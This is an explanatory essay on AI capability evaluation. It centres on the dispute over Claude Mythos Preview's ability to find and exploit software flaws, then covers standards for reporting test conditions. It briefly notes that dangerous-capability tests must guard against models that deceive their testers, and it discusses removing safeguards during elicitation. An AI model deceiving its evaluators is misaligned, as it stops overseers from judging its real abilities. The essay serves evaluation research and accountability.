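A human baseline can also be fixed in advance by how the test problems are grouped. BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic uses, has one group of problems that human experts solved and another that they didn't. Opus 5 solved 91.4% of the first group and 51.8% of the second. "AI solves half the problems that experts didn't" and "AI fails on problems that experts can solve" are both true. But the problems were grouped by the experts' own results, so the experts were bound to score perfectly on the first group and zero on the second. A fair comparison would give the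 model and a new set of experts all the problems together.

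## A worked example: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could spot some of the same software flaws. Both companies described their tests accurately, but the headlines that followed seemed to contradict each other.

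Much of the confusion comes from treating two skills as one: finding a flaw in a program and building a working attack that exploits it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems to test their security), compares the first to noticing a fault in a padlock's design and the second to making a lockpick.

### What Anthropic claimed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It reports thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a related system.

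Anthropic claimed a much bigger advance in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. It advised companies without access to Mythos Preview to start with existing models, which it called "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities". Its figures support the distinction. It ran Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 once each on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes of the two mildest kinds as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten targets, compared with none for Opus 4.6.

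Carlini and colleagues' most striking result was that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, into working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. They disclosed in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the program, and its other extra defences. They also wrote that all the exploits in their post worked against fully protected systems, which isn't true of this test. They probably meant the exploits they were about to describe, which were for newly discovered flaws.

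Anthropic gave more of the conditions in the system card. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits in 250 attempts, a success rate of 72%. It didn't have to find the flaws in Firefox, because Opus 4.6 had already found them. Almost every exploit used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

The phrase "every major operating system" also covers attacks of very different severity. On Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it produced no working exploit for any of them in several thousand scans. Its successful Linux exploits gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the computer.

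Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details. In a later update, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% (1,094) deserved one of those two ratings. Anthropic projected from these rates that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve them. That may be too high, because Anthropic had said it would send the most severe findings to reviewers first.

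In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) still objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model. Five months after the project began, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, according to VulnCheck, a security company. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck.

### AISLE's test

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested eight cheap models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The checks on tasks, tools and effort show how much his test differed from Anthropic's search.

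| Condition | Anthropic's search of OpenBSD | AISLE's test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | the whole project, with each run focused on a different file | one function that contained a known flaw |
| Guidance | a request to find a vulnerability | background on the code and, for OpenBSD, a hint |
| Tools | could run the program and use debuggers | none |
| Effort | about 1,000 runs, for under $20,000 | a single call to each model |

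All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. But not all eight are small. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion at a time.

Fort graded the models from A+ to F on the OpenBSD flaw. One model explained the whole flaw and a second came close, but another called the code "robust". The failures are more significant because, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the prompt specified which part of the code to think about and in what situation.

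Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible plans, but no model built or ran an attack.

### When the flaw has gone

After Fort published, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then gave six models both the original and the repaired code, three times each, and added the results on 9 April. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time. On the repaired code, the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Three models made this mistake in all three runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

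The eight-out-of-eight result therefore means less than it seems to, because three of the models would have reported a flaw whether or not the function had one. They described the real flaw in the original code correctly, so they weren't just guessing, but a programmer couldn't have used their answers to tell safe code from unsafe code.

This matters far more in a large codebase, where almost all the code is safe. If π is the share of functions with a flaw, s is the share of flaws that a detector catches, and f is the share of safe functions that it wrongly flags, then

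share of warnings that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, ten of them have a serious flaw, and the detector catches all ten.

| Safe functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

The first row uses the false alarm rate from Fort's test. If an expert needed half an hour to check each warning, finding the ten real flaws would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. The false alarm rate across a codebase is probably much lower, because a repaired function looks much like a flawed one and most functions don't. But even at a rate of 1%, the expert would check ten false alarms for every real flaw.

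GPT-OSS-120b may be much better than the others, but three correct answers about one function are weak evidence. A model that raised false alarms 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all three right. In another of Fort's tests, GPT-OSS-120b flagged a harmless piece of code as critical.

Tools can remove many false alarms. In Anthropic's search, the model could run the program to check suspected bugs, and another copy of the model then reviewed each report. Fort agrees that a model which flags repaired code would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms, and argues that this is why the system around the model matters so much.

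### How the headlines lost their conditions

Fort wrote that his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve if they had to search by themselves, that he had not tested the models with tools, and that he was not claiming Mythos Preview was incapable. He also accepted that building exploits might depend more on having a leading model.

Readers often saw the result without these caveats. A link to his post reached about 500 points on the forum Hacker News under the title *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One commenter compared Mythos's task to searching a continent for gold, and AISLE's test to pointing the small models at one acre and asking whether it held any.

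In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) linked to AISLE's analysis and called the smaller model "just as good", though he noted that it needed more scaffolding. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Schneier is an adviser to AISLE. The Decoder claimed in the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* that small models "hunt" the same bugs, although the models had not searched for any. The article itself did report the code snippets and the false alarms.

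Fort also made a stronger claim later, writing in a forum comment that Mythos was clearly not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models. The tests in his first post can't support that, because the models didn't have to search.

Anthropic's claim lost some of its conditions in the same way when others repeated it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that the model autonomously found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. But Anthropic's staff had worked with the model to make some of the browser attacks more severe.

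### Making the models search

Semgrep, which also sells code scanners, measured how much difference isolating the function made (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the faulty function, and ran each model eight times on each version. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the three leading models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported the right flaw as their main finding in 2 of 24 runs. Given only the function, they recognised the kind of flaw in all 24.

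The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Across all five models, only one of 40 whole-file runs put the right function first, and even that run missed part of the explanation. With the function isolated, Opus 4.6 fully explained the flaw in one of eight runs.

People have also overstated these results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the models still mostly failed when Semgrep showed them the right function, but the three leading models succeeded every time on the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs and doesn't say how many covered the right file, so Mythos Preview might also have missed it in eight runs.

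The scaffold may matter as well. The Decoder reports that another company, Vidoc Security, ran Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, and the model reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's whole-file test, the same model had missed it all eight times.

AISLE answered the main objection with a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that ran cheap models across the entire core of both operating systems, with no hints about where to look. The scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw, at a cost that clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* gives as under $100. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw.

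Finding new flaws is better evidence than finding a well-known one again, because nobody can tune a scanner towards an answer they don't know. AISLE reports that its full system found several confirmed flaws in FreeBSD that Anthropic had not reported. This supports AISLE's view that a good system can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how the models would compare inside the same system. AISLE also says it doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

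### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

The sceptics' other main example is curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug.

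Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including about a dozen or more for security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than those tools. But he pointed out that the earlier tools had gone first, when curl had more flaws and easier ones to find, and that curl was only one project.

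The scan also didn't test whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws, so it isn't evidence for or against Anthropic's stronger claim. It is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't dramatically better at finding flaws. By late May, the curl team had confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, and only one of them came from the Mythos scan. But many researchers were examining curl, and this was a single scan.

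The Firefox results support the opposite conclusion. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Firefox is larger and more complicated than curl, with more ways for an attacker to get in. But the count doesn't show how many of the 271 an older model would have found with the same time and money.

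### Two versions of Mythos Preview

A separate argument against Anthropic was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was just as good at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models performed similarly in AISI's tests. On the hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today.

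The comparison was accurate for the early checkpoint that AISI had tested. The organisations in Project Glasswing had the newer checkpoint, which did better on the simulated networks described earlier. AISI warned that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. Anthropic said in its system card that outside testers had used an "early snapshot", but the headlines gave only the model's name.

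Some writers also described a different skill from the one AISI tested. Schneier's title is about finding vulnerabilities, and Willison (2026) described AISI's evaluation in the same way. AISI's tasks require a model to find weaknesses in a target and exploit them, so similar scores don't show that two models are equally good at finding flaws in source code.

### Epoch AI's verdict

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploiting, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing members was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch AI judged the jump in exploiting to be clear.

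One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, also helps answer the objection about Firefox's missing defences. It uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and leaves the standard protections on. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Reaching that level only means running code inside the browser's sandbox, not taking over the whole computer.

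Epoch AI couldn't reach a clear conclusion about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, because no public benchmark for this was still hard enough. So it counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. To separate the effect of the new model from the effect of more searching, somebody would have to give an older model the same code and the same budget.

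Anthropic ran the closest thing to such a test, measuring how often its models could make open-source programs crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%, which suggests a real but moderate gain. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Where human review is the bottleneck, that could matter more than a longer list of possible flaws.

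### Rewriting the two headlines

"AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser" would be more accurate as:

> When Claude Mythos Preview is given a program's code, tools and many attempts, it finds serious flaws and exploits them. It exploits flaws far more often than earlier models do, but its lead in finding them is less clear.

A headline about the Firefox result needs to state different conditions: "Mythos Preview exploits Firefox code in 181 of 250 attempts, using known flaws and with key defences removed."

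"Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found" would become:

When shown the faulty code, all eight cheap AI models spotted one flaw that Mythos had found. Only one model fully explained a second flaw, and most of those retested on repaired code raised false alarms.

An editor with room for only a dozen words could use "Mythos far better at exploiting flaws, but lead in finding them unclear" for the first and "Shown where to look, cheap AI models spot a flaw Mythos found" for the second.

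## Reporting test conditions so that others can judge the claim

Most of the conditions that mattered in the Mythos Preview dispute were public, although many people who repeated the results left them out. With other claims, nobody outside the company can find the conditions. To judge a claim, an outsider needs to know what the developer tested, how it ran the test, and what result would have changed its conclusion. Comparing two claims requires the same facts about both.

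### STREAM's 28 requirements

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 requirements in six groups, developed with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is meant for benchmarks in one field, but most of its requirements would suit any evaluation.

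| Group | Requirements | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which danger the test concerns, what scores would suggest danger or safety, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | how many questions there were and of what kind, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | the model version, the active safeguards and the testers' methods |
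| Model performance | 3 | typical and best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | how people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | the conclusion, what would have changed it, and who disagreed |

A developer's report on a model gets half a point for the minimum information and a full point for more detail. The report itself must contain all of this information. If a benchmark's makers have published human scores elsewhere, for example, the developer must repeat them so that readers have the evidence in one place.

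In the elicitation group, a developer should first identify each version of the model it tested and say whether it released one of them. If it tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how far the released model's abilities differ. Anthropic described the version of Mythos Preview that outside testers had as an "early snapshot", but readers can't tell from that how much better the later version was. Testing the released version avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic did this in its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

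The developer should then list its prompts, sampling method, tools, scaffold and any further training. For full marks, it must also give the time and token limits, describe any training data and, if possible, include example prompts. A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" isn't enough, because readers can't tell from it whether the testers tried hard.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it refused to answer. STREAM therefore asks which safeguards the testers left on, how hard they tried to get around them, and how many questions the model refused. In a test by SecureBio, an unreleased OpenAI model labelled "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" scored 56.2% on questions about molecular biology methods and refused none of them. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. Someone who saw only the two scores would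 think they covered the same questions.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always produce the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two of OpenAI's tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that the training used to remove refusals may also damage some abilities, and they recommend testing both versions.

A developer can vary test conditions such as safeguards and tools. STREAM asks developers to report the results of any such variations, or to say that they didn't try any and explain why. This makes it harder to run several setups and publish only the most convenient results.

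Finally, the developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded this before the tests. In STREAM's invented example, a company tells the UK and US governments' testing bodies in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five things happen. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and raising beginners' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. If OpenAI had published a list like this for o3, or Anthropic for its CB-2 threshold, outsiders could have checked the decision. Without a published list, a company can move the threshold after a model has crossed it, and outsiders won't know.

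### Details that could help an attacker

Some of these details are dangerous to publish. Criminals can also use a prompt that gets past a filter, and a sample question may reveal which step of making a weapon is hardest. Companies may also want to keep their best methods from competitors.

STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details from its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. It also allows partial disclosure. Its sample question hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see what kind of task it is and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

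The objection applies to only a small part of what STREAM asks for. It's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that testers allowed five attempts, set a limit of 2 million tokens or tested a near-final checkpoint. A developer that withholds facts like these should give a different reason.

An outside reviewer's statement is useful only if readers know what the reviewer checked. "An independent laboratory reviewed our testing" could mean anything from a phone call to a month of experiments. A summary of METR's work on Opus 5.5 could easily have left out that METR wasn't checking Anthropic's thresholds. A good statement would list the details the reviewer saw, the question it answered, and anything the developer refused to show it. The statement would be stronger if the reviewer had also tried to raise the score itself and reported the result.

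Readers also need to know who chose the outside evaluator and who paid it. Some evaluators publish rules for their own conduct. SecureBio's rules, for example, build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such rules help, but an evaluator that depends on developers for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Three system cards, scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used STREAM to grade what OpenAI had published about o3, Anthropic about Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports were among the most detailed at the time, and all came out before STREAM did. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also co-wrote STREAM. Two of them scored most of the tests separately and settled their differences in a meeting with the third, and the companies had a chance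 to object.

The study counts 23 requirements rather than 28 because it treats alternatives, such as the rules for human and automated grading, as one requirement. Of the 23, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the remaining seven for any test.

Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it is. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 requirements that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For example, on a virology test, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave.

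None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Outsiders most need the last two to judge a claim that a model can't do something, because they show whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the model could have failed the safety test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. Its version asked models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which models must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was hardly concealment. But readers also needed to know that the easier format might not distinguish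 two strong models.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the virology test, but it is much more informative than knowing only that Gemini had improved.

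Developers have a reasonable objection to stating in advance what would change their minds. They weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed rule could force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish a list of results that would indicate higher risk. A developer could depart from the list but would have to explain why.

The study covers only three reports, all from one spring and one field, and its graders had helped write the standard. No later STREAM scores appear to be public, so the available scores don't cover reports from late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, which includes a rating scale for outside experts, fits that impression.

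A company could also get full marks for describing a bad test, as McCaslin and colleagues accept, because STREAM grades only the reporting. They tried to discourage empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether somebody independent had checked the answer key. A clear description of a bad test also helps critics identify its flaws, but it can't protect readers from a company that lies or rigs the test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Outsiders had to measure the cars' emissions on the road to expose this, because a complete report of the laboratory test wouldn't have revealed it.

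### A standard setup and a best effort

Models can be compared fairly only if they are all tested with the same setup, but a claim that a model can't do something needs a best-effort test, which gives the model whatever helps it most. One score therefore can't support both. Best-effort scores are poor for ranking models because a developer may spend months on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. A report can give both kinds of score, as AISI does for hacking tasks by using two token limits.

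STREAM illustrates the difference with an invented model:

| Setup | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| Better scaffold | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Better scaffold, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

Elsewhere, STREAM describes a hypothetical test on which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If that threshold applied here, the model would be cleared under the standard setup but not under the best-effort setup, where its average score and almost all of the interval are above 60%. A developer that published only the standard result would be reporting a true score but wrongly treating it as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

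Between the second and third rows of the example, the testers both raised the limits and began keeping the best of five answers, so nobody can tell which change produced the extra 11 points. It's better to change one condition at a time, at least for the changes that matter most.

When the score depends heavily on spending, the developer can replace the two points with a curve of the kind that Brown recommends.

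Testing every combination of conditions is expensive, and few claims need it. Three scaffolds, four token budgets and safeguards on or off would make 24 combinations, and each might need several runs. A developer can instead run a small pilot to find out which conditions affect the score, then report the standard setup, the best effort and one or two variations in between. STREAM doesn't require extra experiments, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences will meet many of its requirements.

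A small company may be unable to afford even one serious best-effort test. It can still publish its standard score as a claim about what the model can do, but it shouldn't say that the model can't do something, because it hasn't run the test needed to support that.

### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Three other reporting formats have confusingly similar names but add different things.

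*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting mainly on the testers, including who they were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The card should also say when the results will expire, for example after further training or a change in how people use the model. Such an expiry condition would have helped when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards after release.

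Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the topic covering how testers were selected and paid, on which 17 reports scored zero. Some were developers' reports on their own models, where who paid is at least obvious. But readers need to know about access, resources, selection and pay before they rely on an outside body's assurances about withheld details, so STREAM's solution works much better with an audit card attached.

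EvalCards are short summaries of test results for people choosing a model. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) put each score beside its benchmark, scoring rule and prompting method, and list the languages and media that the developer tested. They mark missing facts "N.A" so that readers can see the gaps. When they filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they found that the developer's launch post mentioned training in 119 languages but didn't specify which ones had been tested, so they looked up the benchmarks and compiled a list of 63. They found no specific safety evaluations for that model. For another model, OLMo 2, they found only an average across six safety datasets, which can't show whether the model did badly on one of them.

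Dhar and colleagues also want every report to explain how readers can challenge it, with a form, a responsible team and a deadline for replies. Neither STREAM nor a footnote gives outsiders a place to report mistakes.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working website instead of a form. The site brings together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows which details are missing, who reported the score, and whether other organisations got a different one. It also distinguishes results that share a name but come from different parts of a benchmark.

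Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the maximum length of the model's output. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold.

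Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. I would be careful with that zero, because the site gathers its data from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, and may miss a setting that a developer disclosed on page 150 of a PDF. A disclosure that hard to find is still a problem for anyone comparing models, but it isn't secrecy.

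Developers show little sign of using any of these formats. Dhar and colleagues filled in their three cards themselves and say that the format's usefulness is not yet established. Reuel and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, say that most reporting formats remain proposals. Their site has data from 30 organisations, and they plan to connect it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The site fills in cards from existing data, so it doesn't depend on companies agreeing to complete another form.

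Long disclosures often go unread, and a complete STREAM report on a dozen tests would be long. Evaluation Cards address this with two views of the same record. Researchers can see the exact settings, while the default view uses plain sentences, for example to note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. All five policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted something like this. Nobody has yet shown that reading a short card improves people's judgements, and Dhar and colleagues propose testing this.

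The long version is worth publishing even if few people open it, because most readers will rely on those who do, and they need the details. Stein-Perlman needed only the companies' reports to show that their conclusions didn't follow from their results, and thousands of people could then read his summary.

### What the law requires

Developers can ignore all four of these formats. Some rules have legal force, but none requires a company to publish the full conditions of its tests.

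| Rule | What it asks about test conditions | Who sees the answer | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | strong elicitation that matches likely misusers, and a report on the model's risks | the EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | a summary of risk assessments and of outside testers' role | the public, with redactions | penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
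| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | recommended ways to run and report benchmarks | whoever the tester chooses | nothing |
| US consumer-protection law | evidence for advertised claims, and no misleading omissions | investigators, and the public if there is a case | usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

The EU's Code comes closest to STREAM. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show it another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, when the EU would be able to demand information, ask for access to a model or have it recalled. A company that breaks the Code hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied.

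CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The Code requires tests of such risks to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the methods must guard against models that deceive their testers, and must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. A company worried about well-funded attackers could therefore hardly justify a test with one cheap attempt per task. The standard should also rise over time. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

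The developer must send its report to the AI Office before releasing the model, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This gives officials details that a company wouldn't publish, but it doesn't help a journalist or a customer, who may see only a summary of the report.

The Code also requires tests by independent outsiders, with two exceptions. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that a developer can skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance. A company could therefore avoid outside testing by citing a comparison of benchmark scores, which itself needs outside checking.

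California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't list test conditions among the required contents, so a developer can comply without giving its token budget or number of attempts. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

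SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could matter more than the reports, because a claim like "Our model failed every weapons test" might be true and still mislead if the testers had left the model's refusals on. Only California's attorney general can sue. A million-dollar penalty is small for these companies, but a public finding that one of them had misled people about catastrophic risk would do it more harm.

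NIST, the US government's standards institute, has published draft advice, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March 2026. A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may hide assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

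Advice like this can become binding through a contract. NIST says it wants good evaluation practice to inform purchases. A government department or a hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the seller reports its tests in the recommended way. The buyer would still need further guidance on some points. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of governments that test AI, does not cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results in its guidance. For the extra problems of testing agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

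Consumer-protection law covers more claims than any of the other rules, although it doesn't mention AI benchmarks. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and leaving out a fact can be enough. Companies also need evidence for a claim before they make it. The Workado case shows that the FTC will apply this requirement to an accuracy figure from the wrong kind of test.

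The FTC may now apply the same law to claims about safety. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigations haven't established that either company misled anyone, but they show that a US regulator can obtain internal test records without a special AI law. However, the public usually learns what such records contain only if the FTC brings a case, often years after people relied on the claim.

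### A short template

A developer can report the essential conditions of most tests in ten lines. The right-hand column shows them for Larch, an invented model. Larch's developer announced that the model had failed to take over any test network, and a newspaper ran the story under the headline "New AI model can't break into company networks, tests show".

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
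| The claim and its scope | Larch can't take over an ordinary company network |
| Model version and safeguards | near-final checkpoint, with refusals and filters off |
| Tasks | ten simulated office networks, all chosen before testing |
| Tools and surroundings | command line and common attack software; no internet access and no defenders |
| Standard setup and result | one attempt at each network, 2 million tokens: 0 of 10 taken over |
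| Best effort and result | custom scaffold, ten attempts at each network, 50 million tokens per attempt: 3 of 10 taken over |
| Comparison | the previous model took over none in either setup |
| What would overturn the claim | taking over any network in either setup, as recorded before testing |
| Who ran and checked the test | the developer; an outside laboratory, paid by the developer, saw the withheld prompts and confirmed the three successes |
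| What nobody tested | the released version, defended networks, and people working with the model |

The announcement was true of the standard setup, but the best effort overturned the claim under the developer's own rule. The template also shows that Larch has improved on the previous model, which the standard setup had hidden. An accurate headline would be:

> With safeguards off, new AI model takes over three of ten undefended test networks when given ten tries at each
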